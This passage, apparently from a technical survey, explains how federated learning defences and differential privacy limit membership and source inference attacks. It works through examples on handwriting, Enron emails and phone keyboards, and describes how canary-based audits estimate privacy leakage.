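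The server no longer has any individual models to test, and source inference did no better than guessing in every experiment. Rounding to five digits per parameter reduced the CIFAR-100 model's accuracy to about 53%, compared with 55% for ordinary federated averaging, and clients sent 1.81 times as much data. Using eight digits removed the loss of accuracy. With a fully trusted shuffler, which can compress the messages, the five-digit version needed only 1.03 times the usual traffic.

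Athanasiou and colleagues state that the server learns nothing beyond the total, but the example shows that it learns slightly more. If all three clients had sent 2, the total would also be 6, but the server would have counted 6, 6 and 6 ones instead of 3, 6 and 13. The counts still don't show which client sent which value.

A chain of shufflers is best understood as another form of secure aggregation with different trust requirements. Common masking protocols let a group of clients, often just over half, reconstruct the masks of a client that disconnects, but a group of that size could also help the server unmask a client's update. The chain is safe as long as one shuffler is honest.

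The two approaches also share most of their weaknesses. Athanasiou and colleagues argue that comparing rounds doesn't help the server, because it sees only totals. But Kerkouche and colleagues show that totals can be enough when the participants change, and Athanasiou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't consider attacks that separate totals into individual contributions. They also assume that the server follows the protocol, which excludes the inconsistent models of Pasquini and colleagues and the manipulated training in *Where Does This Data Come From?*. The server can still guess whose data was used from what it knows about the clients, such as which hospital treats children.

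All the tests used single records that the server already knew were in the training data. Running a new scan of Maria through the finished model would reveal as much with the shuffler as without it.

### Changing what clients send

Other defences let the server see individual updates but make them less informative. In the test of private layers, the attacker tries to find out whether a client took part, which is tracing. In the tests of the other three defences below, the attacker has a single record and tries to find out which client holds it or whether a particular client trained on it. None of these attackers looks for a person whose records are spread over several clients.

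| Defence | Attack in the tests | Did the attacker take the defence into account? |
|---|---|---|
| Private layers | Did this client take part? | Partly: it trained on the reduced updates |
| Secret polarization network | Which participant has this record? | No |
| FinP | Which client has this record? | The server runs the defence but uses the ordinary attack |
| Joint client defence | Did this client train on this record? | Resisting such attackers is a stated aim |

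With **private layers**, each client shares the lower layers of its network, which detect general patterns, and keeps the upper layers on its device. *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers* (Jourdan, Boutet and Frindel, 2021) tests this on models that recognise activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. The two datasets covered 24 and 58 people, with each person as one client.

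Half of the people took part in the initial training. Everyone then trained the resulting model on recordings they had held back, and the server tried to tell from these updates who had taken part earlier. With private layers, its accuracy on the smaller dataset was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The defence also made the activity models 1% to 7% more accurate on average, because each person's upper layers adapted to that person's movements. Adding noise to the updates protected people less and made the models 6% to 10% less accurate.

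With 24 people, the test is too small to show that the leak is gone, because one person changes the result by about four percentage points. A server could also attach its own upper layers to a client's lower layers and measure the completed model's loss, which Jourdan and colleagues did not try. Face experiments by Melis and colleagues showed that the lower layers can be revealing by themselves.

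**The secret polarization network** of Fan and colleagues adds a private branch to the shared network instead of removing layers from it. Each class gets a random code of +1s and −1s, and the branch learns to produce the right code for each input. This second task changes the shared layers' gradients, and other participants can't calculate the changes because they don't have the branch. The task also helps the network separate the classes, and on CIFAR-10 it made the federated model 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate.

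Fan and colleagues tested the network against their reconstruction attack, the form of source inference they call tracing. They scored each defence by multiplying the model's accuracy by the attacker's error and averaging over several defence strengths. With batches of eight CIFAR-10 images, their network scored 0.64, compared with 0.58 for added noise and 0.50 to 0.54 for sharing only some of the gradients. These scores don't show how often the attacker was right, because a model with 80% accuracy and an attacker error of 0.5 gets the same 0.40 as one with 50% accuracy and an error of 0.8. Part of the network's advantage may therefore come from higher model accuracy.

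The attacker used a standard reconstruction method that ignores the private branch. Fan and colleagues argue that reconstruction must fail once the secret gradients are large enough. However, they prove that reconstruction works when the disturbance is small, which doesn't rule out every attack when the disturbance is large. An attacker who measured each model's loss on the record wouldn't need to reconstruct anything.

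**FinP** (Zhao, Srewa and Elmalaki, 2025), short for fairness in privacy, is designed to spread the risk of source inference more evenly among clients. Clients with unusual data, such as someone whose disability affects how they walk, are easier to identify. The server ranks clients by how strongly their models appear to overfit. Those near the top train under tighter constraints, and the server gives high-risk updates less weight in the average. In tests on handwriting, motion-sensor recordings and CIFAR-10, FinP reduced differences in risk by up to 57%, while the model's accuracy stayed within 1.75% of ordinary federated training.

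Making clients' risks equal doesn't necessarily make them low. If the server could identify one client's records 80% of the time and another's 40%, bringing both to 60% would remove the difference but leave the average unchanged. Reducing a client's weight also doesn't protect that client from the server, which has already received the full update. Only the tighter constraints on training can do that, and the evidence for such measures is mixed. Athanasiou and colleagues tested the common ways of limiting overfitting and found almost no effect on source inference, because clients' models still differ when their data do.

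**The joint client defence** in *United We Defend* (January 2026) is for federations where only some clients want protection. It responds to a problem with defending alone. If one hospital trains more cautiously than the rest, its records become harder to distinguish from records that nobody used, but easier to distinguish from the other hospitals' records. An attacker may therefore find it easier to tell whether that particular hospital used a record.

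The clients that want protection form a group and do three things:

1. In each round, they divide the classes among themselves, and each trains only on its records from those classes. The group as a whole still covers every class.
2. Each client brings back some of the omitted records that would help the model most.
3. They add noise to their updates that cancels within the group. Three clients might add 4, −1 and −3 to the same parameter, which hides each update without changing the average.

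The paper reports that this made seven membership inference attacks much less effective on three datasets, with a small loss of accuracy. All seven track a record's behaviour over many rounds, which defeats many older defences. The method assumes everyone in the group is honest, which is more plausible for hospitals under one administration, or for one person's devices, than for strangers.

Training less often on each record should protect that record better than it protects a person with many records. If a client skips Maria's handwritten 3s in one round, it may still train on her 7s, and the model can learn much of the same style from those.

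## Differential privacy for records, people and clients

Masks and shufflers hide clients' updates from the server, but the finished model still depends on everyone's data as much as before. Differential privacy weakens that dependence by limiting how far any one contribution can move the model, then adding enough random noise to obscure the remaining effect. This puts a proven limit on how well any tracing attack can work, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. However, the limit can be so loose that it rules out almost nothing, and it often applies to a single record even when the attacker is looking for a person.

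### A limit on every attack

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one unit of data, such as one person's records. A training algorithm M, which involves some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair, in either order, and every set S of possible models. A smaller ε (epsilon) means that the two datasets lead to more similar models. δ (delta) allows for rare failures. Developers usually keep it well below 1/n for n people, according to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026). An algorithm that published one random person's data in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ of about 1/n, so a δ of that size is no protection.

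The limit on tracing follows in one step. Let D include Maria's data and D′ be the same dataset without them, and let S contain every model that would make the attacker answer "member". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is the false positive rate (FPR):

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives another limit, which matters when ε is large:

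TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR − δ)/e^ε

The table shows the best results these limits allow when δ is negligible. The last column assumes that one candidate in ten is a member.

| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest AUC | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.62 | 15% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.73 | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 0.88 | 45% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.98 | 86% |
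| 8 | almost 100% | almost 100% | above 0.999 | 99.7% |

If an attacker initially thinks it 10% likely that a particular person took part in training, then under differential privacy with ε = 1 the attacker can end up at most 23% sure. At ε = 4 that limit rises to 86%, and at ε = 8 the guarantee rules out very little.

These figures describe the best possible attacker. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (Su, 2024) treats the definition as a statistical test between two datasets, run by someone who knows exactly how likely each output is under both. Real attackers know much less and usually do much worse. The attack on the Enron model by Kandpal and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.88 with no protection, and 0.88 is also the highest AUC that ε = 2 allows. A guarantee of ε = 2 for every sender would therefore not prove that this attack had become weaker, though in practice it probably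 would have.

The limit applies to anything an attacker computes from the model, whether the attack uses shadow models, a reference model or the average of a thousand losses. Bafna and Ullman use the same inequality in reverse to prove that if a tracing attack succeeds often enough, the algorithm it attacked wasn't private at a small ε. For example, an attack can identify 90% of members at a 1% false positive rate only if ε is at least about 4.5. Researchers can therefore use an attack's success rates to estimate ε.

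Differential privacy ensures only that taking part in training hardly changes Maria's chance of being accused of it. She can still be falsely accused, for example because the model was trained on her sister's data.

### What counts as one unit

The definition leaves open what the two datasets differ in, and an ε means little until the developer has specified it.

| Privacy unit | The datasets differ in | Fits |
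|---|---|---|
| Record | One scan, email or image | People with one record each |
| Subject | All of one person's records, at every client | Patients, shoppers, writers |
| Client | All of one client's data | Phones with one owner; hospitals that want to hide that they took part |

Most work on private language models has used the record as its unit, according to Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. That protects people unequally. If Maria has k records, going from the dataset with her to the one without her takes k steps, and each step can multiply the probabilities by e^ε. A record-level guarantee of (ε, δ) therefore gives her only

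(kε, δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1))

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for each record, the guarantee weakens like this:

| Maria's records | Her ε | Her δ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.000001 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.000004 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.00003 | 55% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.013 | almost 100% |

At 20 records the formula gives a δ above 1, which guarantees nothing. This is the worst case, and Chua and colleagues point to a more exact calculation for DP-SGD. DP-SGD is the standard private training method, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise to the average. Even so, people often have far more than ten records. In the version of the Enron data that Chua and colleagues used, senders averaged 13 emails, and one had 5,049.

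### Private federated averaging

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, built a client-level guarantee into federated averaging. They were thinking of phone keyboards, where one owner may type thousands of training examples, so converting a record-level guarantee would have cost far too much. A round goes like this:

1. The server picks each client independently with a small probability, so the number of clients varies from round to round.
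2. Each chosen client trains on its own data. If its update is longer than a maximum length S, the client shortens it to S and keeps its direction.
3. The server adds up the updates and divides by the number of clients it expected to pick.
4. The server adds normally distributed noise to every parameter, with a standard deviation of z · S divided by that expected number. The setting z controls the strength of the protection.
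5. A calculation called the moments accountant updates the total ε for all the rounds so far.

Clipping a client's whole update limits the contribution that the noise must mask, however many records the client has. Dividing the summed updates by the expected number of clients also helps, because an extra client then changes the sum but not the divisor.

The three clinics from the first section had updates of +1.0, 0 and −0.5. Suppose the clinics count equally and S is 0.5. Clinic A shortens its update from 1.0 to 0.5, and the average falls from 0.17 to 0. With z = 1, the server then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5/3 = 0.17, as large as the original average. With 5,000 clients, the noise would be 0.0001, which is why the method suits phones much better than hospitals.

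McMahan and colleagues tested it on a small next-word model and posts by 763,430 Reddit users. The ε values are for δ = 10⁻⁹.

| Users per round | ε | Correct next words | ε with 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, no protection | none | 17.62% | none |
| 5,000 | 4.6 | 17.49% | 1.2 |
| 1,667 | 2.3 | 17.04% | 0.99 |
| 1,250 | 2.0 | 16.33% | 0.99 |

Protection at ε = 4.6 barely reduced accuracy but required about 60 times as much computation, because each round needs many more users. For comparison, McMahan and colleagues had found that a model's accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points when it trained on public posts instead of text more typical of phone keyboards.

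The private accuracies are estimates. Training with 5,000 users per round would have taken too much computation, so McMahan and colleagues trained with 100 users and the amount of noise that 5,000 would have needed. They checked this shortcut once, against a model trained with 1,250 users per round, and the two models learned almost identically. The last column is calculated for a hypothetical dataset of 100 million users.

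They conclude that someone with the model can't infer whether a particular user's data went into it. That conclusion is too strong for ε = 4.6, which still allows an attack to identify up to 99% of members at a 1% false positive rate, or up to 10% at a 0.1% rate. With 100 million users, ε falls to 1.2, and the limit at a 1% false positive rate falls to about 3%. A large population helps because each user is less likely to be picked in any round.

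The total ε covers the shared models from every round, so it also limits what participants can learn by watching the whole of training. With a million clients, 1,000 of them in each round and z = 1, ε grows from 1.3 after a thousand rounds to 8.1 after a million. Selecting 10,000 clients per round with the same z raises those figures to 3.1 and 187. A hospital that joins every round gets no privacy benefit from random selection.

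The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't know which clients took part in which round, but an eavesdropper on the network may know this.

### Who adds the noise

In McMahan and colleagues' method, the server receives every update before adding noise, so the privacy guarantee holds against outsiders and other participants but not against the server.

Clients can instead add the noise themselves before sending their updates. Each update then has to be safe on its own, which takes much more noise in total. If hiding one client takes noise with standard deviation s, a trusted server can add that amount once to the sum, and dividing by n clients leaves s/n in the average. If all n clients add it, their noise partly cancels, but the average still contains s/√n. For the same ε, the average is therefore √n times as noisy as with a trusted server, which is about 71 times for 5,000 clients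 and 4 times for 16.

As a compromise, each client can add a small share of the noise and use secure aggregation, so that the server sees only the total, which includes all the noise. The clients then have to trust one another, because any client that secretly leaves out its share weakens everyone's protection.

Hospitals can also add noise during local training to protect individual records or patients, without trying to hide that the hospital took part. The server then receives updates that are already private for each patient, and the noise has to mask only one patient's influence, not the whole hospital's.

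### When a person's data are at several clients

Subject-level protection treats all of a person's records as one. Suri and colleagues tested a method for this called Hierarchical Gradient Averaging. In each batch, the client averages the gradients of all records from the same person, clips that average and adds noise scaled to the clipping limit.

Suppose a batch contains three of Maria's records, with gradients of 2, 1.5 and 2.5, and the clipping limit is 1. Record-level clipping shortens each gradient to 1, so together they contribute 3. Subject-level clipping averages them to 2 and shortens that to 1, so Maria has no more influence on the batch than someone with a single record.

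A client can do this only for the records it holds. If hospitals A and B each guarantee ε = 2 to their own patients, Maria, who is a patient at both, has a worst-case ε of 4. Hospitals could account for this by assuming that nobody is a patient at more than, say, three of them, and adding enough noise for three. That avoids comparing patient lists, but the extra noise makes the model less accurate for everyone, even if few patients attend more than one hospital.

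A client-level guarantee can be weaker for a person than its ε suggests. The definition of McMahan and colleagues compares a federation with and without a client. If Maria withdraws her records from hospital A, however, the hospital still takes part and only its update changes. Under the definition, this change takes two steps, removing hospital A with her records and adding it back without them. A client-level ε of 1 therefore gives a patient of one hospital a worst-case ε of 2. Maria has records at hospitals A and B, so her worst-case ε is 4. Client-level and person-level guarantees match only if each person's data are all on one client that holds nobody else's, like a phone with one owner.

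Client-level protection also reduces the model's accuracy more than necessary when hospitals only want to protect patients. It has to hide everything that a hospital's thousands of patients have in common, which may be what the other hospitals joined the federation to learn.

### Tracing writers in a protected model

Suri and colleagues repeated their 2022 handwriting experiment with record-level, person-level and client-level differential privacy, at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, again with fresh samples. In the client-level version, each client added its own noise. The share of non-members flagged can be calculated from the other attack figures.

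| Privacy unit | Attack accuracy | Members caught | Non-members flagged | Accuracy of the handwriting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82% | 89% | 25% | 91.9% |
| Record | 73% | 83% | 37% | 85.1% |
| Subject | 65% | 88% | 58% | 81.5% |
| Client | 51% | 98% | 96% | 41.0% |

Only client-level noise stopped the attack, but it also ruined the model. Averaging over just 16 clients removes little of the noise, so the 41.0% result is not evidence of what would happen in a federation of millions of phones with a trusted server.

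Subject-level protection reduced the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points more than record-level protection did, and lowered the attack's accuracy by a further 8 points. Suri and colleagues describe the remaining risk as close to random. An attack accuracy of 65% is clearly better than guessing, but it is weak evidence that any particular person is a member. If one candidate in ten were a member, about 14% of the people the attack flagged would be members, compared with 28% without protection. The result is consistent with the privacy guarantee, since ε = 4 allows an attack accuracy of up to 98%.

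Record-level differential privacy protected writers better than its formal guarantee would suggest. Each writer had about 70 training images, which made the guarantee for a whole writer worthless, but the attack still scored 9 points lower. The noise probably made it harder for the model to learn anything, including each writer's style.

A smaller ε weakened the attacks further and made the model worse:

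| Privacy unit | ε = 4 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 85.0% | 81.9% | 76.9% | 68.9% |
| Subject | 81.5% | 76.3% | 69.3% | 57.4% |

At ε = 1, where the formal limit starts to mean something for a person, subject-level protection cost this model over 22 percentage points.

### Noise against a curious server

Li and colleagues tested noise as a defense against a server that examines each client's model after the first round. Because the server was the attacker, the clients added the noise during their own training. The table shows the effect of subject-level noise, averaged over ten targets per dataset.

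| Data | ε | Attack accuracy, before and after | Model's accuracy on training data, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial people | 22.0 | 89% → 53% | 74.8% → 54.9% |
| Shakespeare roles | 15.0 | 73% → 68% | 4.7% → 0.002% |
| FEMNIST handwriting | 30.6 | 61% → 48% | 17.6% → 11.6% |

Li and colleagues highlight the first row, where attack accuracy fell by 36 percentage points and the model's accuracy fell by 20. The 20-point loss overstates how much usefulness the model lost, because even without noise it had only memorised its training data, as described earlier.

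Record-level noise did almost as well on the artificial people, lowering attack accuracy from 88% to 54% for the same loss. On the Shakespeare roles, subject-level noise made the model useless and barely affected the attack. Li and colleagues still conclude that subject-level noise is the stronger defence, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only ten targets per dataset and models trained for only one round.

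None of these ε values gives a useful guarantee. At ε = 15, the formal bound allows an attacker to identify practically every member with practically no false positives, so any protection observed here has been shown only against the one attack tested.

### Three Enron senders or six

Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned their language model on the Enron emails with record-level protection, which makes each email the privacy unit. Because there were only 68 members and 68 non-members, the percentages they report at fixed false positive rates correspond to small numbers of people.

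| Protection | Model's loss | AUC | Members caught at 1% FPR | Members caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.43 | 0.88 | 3 of 68 | 19 of 68 |
| ε = 32 | 2.67 | 0.68 | 7 of 68 | 7 of 68 |
| ε = 8 | 2.71 | 0.67 | 6 of 68 | 7 of 68 |
| ε = 2 | 2.77 | 0.65 | 6 of 68 | 8 of 68 |

At a 1% false positive rate, detection seems to have doubled under record-level protection, from 4.4% to 8.8%. Kandpal and colleagues take this as a sign that such protection can fail people with many records. Their argument is sound, but this result is weak support for it because the difference is only three people. Also, 1% of 68 non-members is less than one person, so a single non-member with an unusually high score can change the result considerably. The fall in detection at a 5% false positive rate, from 19 people to 7 or 8, is harder to attribute to chance.

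The three protected models were almost equally hard to attack, although ε = 32 guarantees practically nothing even for a single email. So the exact amount of noise can't explain most of the drop in AUC. The protected models had also learned much less than the unprotected one, whose loss fell below 2.67 a third of the way through its first pass over the data. An unprotected model stopped at that point might have been about as hard to attack, and would have needed a fraction of the computing time, since private training took 24 hours and ordinary training took 1.5.

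### Protecting every author of a language model's data

Kandpal and colleagues didn't try to protect all of a sender's emails together, partly because there were too few senders. Research on user-level protection typically involves around 100,000 users. Training software would also have to draw batches by person, which standard tools don't support, and an email thread with several authors doesn't belong to any one person.

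In 2024, two groups addressed part of this problem for central rather than federated training. Chua and colleagues compared two methods for protecting each person in the data. The first keeps at most k records per person and adds enough noise to protect all k together. The second picks a random group of people at each step, averages each person's gradients over several records, clips that average and adds noise, much as in private federated averaging.

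They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, on emails from about 18,000 Enron senders and on summaries of about 180 books, counting each book as a person. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| ε | Enron, at most k emails per sender | Enron, averaged per sender | Book summaries, averaged per book |
|---|---|---|---|
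| No protection | 19.53 | 18.64 | 24.12 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.02 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.15 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.29 |
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.43 |

Averaging each person's gradients was usually slightly better, but the choice of method mattered far less than whether to protect people at all. On the emails, even ε = 8 raised perplexity by half. The increase was smaller on the book summaries and hardly depended on ε. There were so few books that the private models may have learned little from the summaries at any setting.

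Which records a developer keeps can also matter. When each sender could contribute only ten emails, keeping the longest ones gave the best model. With averaging, joining all of a person's texts and drawing random passages from them worked best. When ε was small, keeping fewer records per person sometimes helped, because each extra record required more noise.

In theory, one method should need less noise when people's gradients are nearly alike. Chua and colleagues found that this would require the gradients to lie within about a tenth of the clipping limit of one another, but the actual distances were about as large as the limit. The proof that the method is optimal assumes that all records come from the same distribution. The method would also save the most noise for people who write alike, who are the hardest to trace and therefore least in need of protection.

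Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) ran similar experiments on a model with 350 million parameters, using news articles and posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. According to Chua and colleagues, Charles's group also found that averaging per person usually gave better models, and added a rule for choosing how many records to use from each person. These models are thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones.

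Perplexity measures how much protection worsens a model's predictions, but not how well it stops an attack. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) says it is still unclear how well differential privacy protects in practice, especially across different fine-tuning methods. It compares full fine-tuning with lighter methods like LoRA. An earlier study had tested only one value of ε.

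### Google's keyboard

Differential privacy is widely used for simpler tasks than training large language models. Su lists Google, Apple, Microsoft and LinkedIn among the companies that have adopted it, and the US Census Bureau used it for data from the 2020 census. The ε values of two such systems can be compared only if both systems protect the same unit over the same period.

The main example in federated learning is Gboard, the subject of *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023). Kandpal and colleagues cite it as a successful use of user-level protection in industry, and note that such systems have so far involved small models that run on phones. Gboard's scale suits the method: the Japanese model described earlier used more devices per round than the 5,000 users in the most accurate private estimate by McMahan and colleagues, and drew on a far larger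 population.

The 2017 calculation assumes that the server can pick any client at random, but a phone may be switched off, offline or in use. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) presents a training method whose privacy guarantee doesn't depend on random selection. Someone who uses two phones counts as two clients, so their ε can be up to twice that of someone with one phone.

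Google's newer system could remove the need to trust the operator to add the noise. If the secure hardware that runs the training also clips each phone's contribution and adds the noise, the operator never sees the result without noise. Phone owners then depend on the security of the hardware and on being able to check which program it runs.

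## Tracing as a privacy audit and as evidence of data use

Differential privacy limits how well any attack can work, so an attack that works well proves that the privacy parameter ε is not small. Developers use this to test their own systems, a practice called privacy auditing. Outsiders can run the same attacks to show that a company trained a model on their data without permission. Their evidence is much weaker because, unlike developers, they usually don't know who was in the training data and so can't count an attack's mistakes.

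### Turning error rates into a lower bound

Under differential privacy, an attack's true positive rate (TPR) is at most e^ε · FPR + δ, where FPR is the false positive rate. Solving for ε gives

ε ≥ log((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The matching limit on correct "non-member" answers gives

ε ≥ log((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR))

An auditor calculates both and uses the larger. Suppose an attack catches 30% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, and δ is too small to matter. The first formula gives log(0.30/0.01) = log 30 = 3.4, and the second gives log(0.99/0.70) = 0.35. So ε is at least 3.4. If the developer had promised ε = 2 for the same privacy unit, the promise would be false. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists mistakes that can cause this, including faulty proofs, rounding errors in computer arithmetic and careless handling of the random number generator.

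The figure of 3.4 is based on exact rates, but an auditor only has estimates from a limited number of trials. To allow for chance, the auditor uses the lowest true positive rate and the highest false positive rate that fit the results. The table shows the results of this adjustment for the same 30% and 1%, at 95% confidence, using the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence limits for a proportion.

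| Tested | Members caught | Non-members flagged | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 members, 100 non-members | 30 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 of each | 300 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 of each | 3,000 | 100 | 3.2 |

Even an attack that correctly classified 100 members and 100 non-members would prove only that ε is at least 3.3, because an attack that makes no mistakes in 100 trials could still have a true error rate of up to 3.6%.

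The auditor also has to fix the attack's threshold before looking at the final results, because picking whichever threshold gives the highest ε exaggerates the leak. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing tool from Meta that tries many thresholds and reports the highest upper confidence limit for ε. This is a cautious way to score risk, but the result can be higher than the true ε, so it can't prove that a privacy promise is false.

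Clopper–Pearson limits also require independent trials. Auditors traditionally get them by training the model thousands of times, including the test record in about half of the runs. Federated training can take weeks, so auditors prefer to insert many canaries (artificial records or clients) into a single run. But then all the results depend on the same model, so one unusual run can affect every canary. Xiang and colleagues developed a way to calculate a valid bound from such dependent results.

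### Why a failed attack proves little

A lower bound of 0.5 may mean that the system is private or that the attack was weak, since the true ε could be 0.5, 5 or 50. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited central training on CIFAR-10 photographs with a guaranteed ε of 8. Their method showed that ε was at least about 6.7, while two earlier methods gave lower bounds of only 4.7 and 3.3. Anyone who took 3.3 as the true ε would have thought the training much more private than it was. The earlier methods were weaker because they reduced each canary's score to a guess of "in" or "out", which discarded information.

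The PrivacyGuard tests show the same problem on a model trained without privacy noise. One attack gave an ε of 2.37 when it used shadow models trained with and without each image. With no other change, it gave 1.11 when it used only shadow models trained without the image.

Differential privacy has to protect the most unusual person in the data, so an audit whose canaries resemble only typical people can miss the worst leaks. The canaries also have to match the privacy unit, because an audit with single-record canaries reveals little about the risk to someone with hundreds of records.

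### Canary clients

*CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) audits federated training with client-level differential privacy by measuring how easily a client could be detected if its data were as unusual as possible. The server is honest and sees only the noisy total of the clients' updates. The auditor acts as a client with a single artificial record, and designs that record to move the model in a direction that no other client moves it.

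Suppose a model has two parameters, and ordinary clients change only the first. If a canary raises the second by 1, an auditor only has to distinguish that rise from the noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, an auditor who guesses that the canary took part if the second parameter rises by more than 0.5 is right 84% of the time, whether or not it did. This gives ε ≥ log(0.84/0.16) ≈ 1.7.

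In a real model, the audit goes like this:

1. Simulate ordinary clients with public data that resemble theirs.
2. Start with random pixels or words, and adjust them until the record's update is nearly at right angles to the simulated clients' updates.
3. Freeze the shared model and run 100 trial rounds with different clients each time. Include the canary in each round with a probability of one half.
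4. After each round, multiply the noisy total by the canary's update, parameter by parameter, and add up the products. A high sum suggests that the canary took part.
5. Convert the error rates into an ε for one round, then combine the rounds into an ε for the whole training run.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 8,408 simulated users, the guaranteed ε was 50 and the audit measured about 6. For a single round, the measured ε was typically four to five times lower than the theoretical value.

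Several features of the method distort this measurement. With 100 trials, a single mistake limits the ε for one round to about 3.9, while an attack that makes no mistakes gives an infinite value. Maddock and colleagues also chose the best threshold after seeing the scores, which raises the result. Combining the rounds assumes that the server picks clients at random, which real phone systems can't do. The trial rounds also use clients' time without improving the model, although Maddock and colleagues suggest ways to avoid that.

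*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) avoids the trial rounds by adding 1,000 canary clients to one ordinary training run. Each canary has no data and is assigned a random direction. Whenever it takes part, it sends an update in that direction with the maximum length the clipping limit allows. In a model with millions of parameters, random directions are almost at right angles to one another and to real clients' updates, so nobody has to design the directions.

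After training, the auditor measures the cosine of the angle between each canary's direction and the final model. The cosine is 0 if they are at right angles and higher if the model moved in the canary's direction. For a canary that took no part in training, the cosine is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters. For the language model tested, which has 4.1 million parameters, the standard deviation is about 0.0005. The auditor can therefore compare the 1,000 measured cosines with this distribution, without having to train a second model to find out how absent canaries would score.

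Andrew and colleagues trained the model to predict words in posts by 341,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, each of whom took part in exactly one of 2,048 rounds. The first two estimates in the table come from fitting normal distributions to the scores. The last column is a conventional 95% lower bound.

| Guaranteed ε | Estimate, every round visible | Estimate, final model only | Lower bound, final model only |
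|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45,800 | 4.60 | 2.88 |
| 300 | 382 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 89 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

Someone who sees how the model changes after every round can detect far more than an outsider with only the finished model. With little or no noise, the canaries were almost perfectly detectable in the round they joined, but much of that signal had disappeared by the end of training.

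Andrew and colleagues warn that their estimate is not a formal bound. The second row confirms this, since the estimate of 382 exceeds the maximum of 300 that the training guarantees. Conventional lower bounds can instead understate the leak, because with 1,000 canaries they can't exceed 6.24. An auditor therefore can't use them to tell a serious leak from a total one.

The low estimates for the final model also depend on each client taking part only once. They rose sharply when canaries took part up to eight times, so a hospital that joins every round should expect much less protection than a phone that joins one. Because a canary's update is random, the audit tests only whether a client's contribution is detectable, not whether an attacker with a new scan of Maria could recognise her in the model.

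The method's canaries lowered the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a company could create them by replacing the updates of a small fraction of its real clients.

Andrew and colleagues also tested CANIFE on a small image model with a guaranteed ε of 34.5. CANIFE's estimates averaged 0.88, but a stronger attack proved that ε was at least 1.82. Their own method estimated 6.8. The true value could be anywhere from 1.82 to 34.5, so the test shows that CANIFE's average estimate was too low but doesn't show that 6.8 was right.

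### Votes on synthetic text

Some federated systems no longer train a model on clients' data at all. In Private Evolution, clients help a server produce artificial data that resemble their own:

1. The server sends every client the same bank of artificial texts.
2. Each client compares its own texts with the bank, and each text votes for the five most similar entries.
3. The client scales its votes so that their total is the same however many texts it has, and clips them.
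4. The server receives the sum of all clients' votes, with noise added.
5. The server keeps the most popular entries and has a language model write more like them.

*Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, Meta, September 2026) audits this method for user-level privacy, where the unit is a person with all their texts. The auditor knows the texts of one canary user and replaces 64 of the 8,192 entries in the bank with probes that this user would probably vote for. If the probes receive more votes than expected, the user probably took part.

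Some canaries were real users, and the probes for them were paraphrases of their reviews or tweets. Others were artificial users whose texts were random strings of characters. Real users' texts rarely resemble random strings, so almost nobody else votes for those probes. The table gives the 95% lower bound for the most exposed of five canaries. The guaranteed ε was 1.695.

| Attack | Yelp reviews | Tweets |
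|---|---|---|
| Real user, unchanged bank | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Real user, best paraphrases | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Artificial user, best random strings | 1.11 | 1.09 |

At ε = 1.695, an attacker who starts out 10% sure that someone took part can become at most 38% sure. The limit would be 25% at ε = 1.11 and 16% at ε = 0.56. The bounds are low partly because an eligible user took part in a round only 10% of the time, so most trials with an eligible canary contained no signal.

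Aketi and colleagues' conclusion that attacks on natural text fall far short of the theoretical limit depends on the bank. When they gave the language model three public examples to imitate, the bank resembled real tweets more closely and the bound for a real user rose to 0.93, over half of the guaranteed ε. The results for the unchanged bank are also unstable, since an appendix gives 0.48 for tweets instead of 0.25. Small differences between the attacks on real users therefore mean little, but the artificial users were consistently easier to detect.

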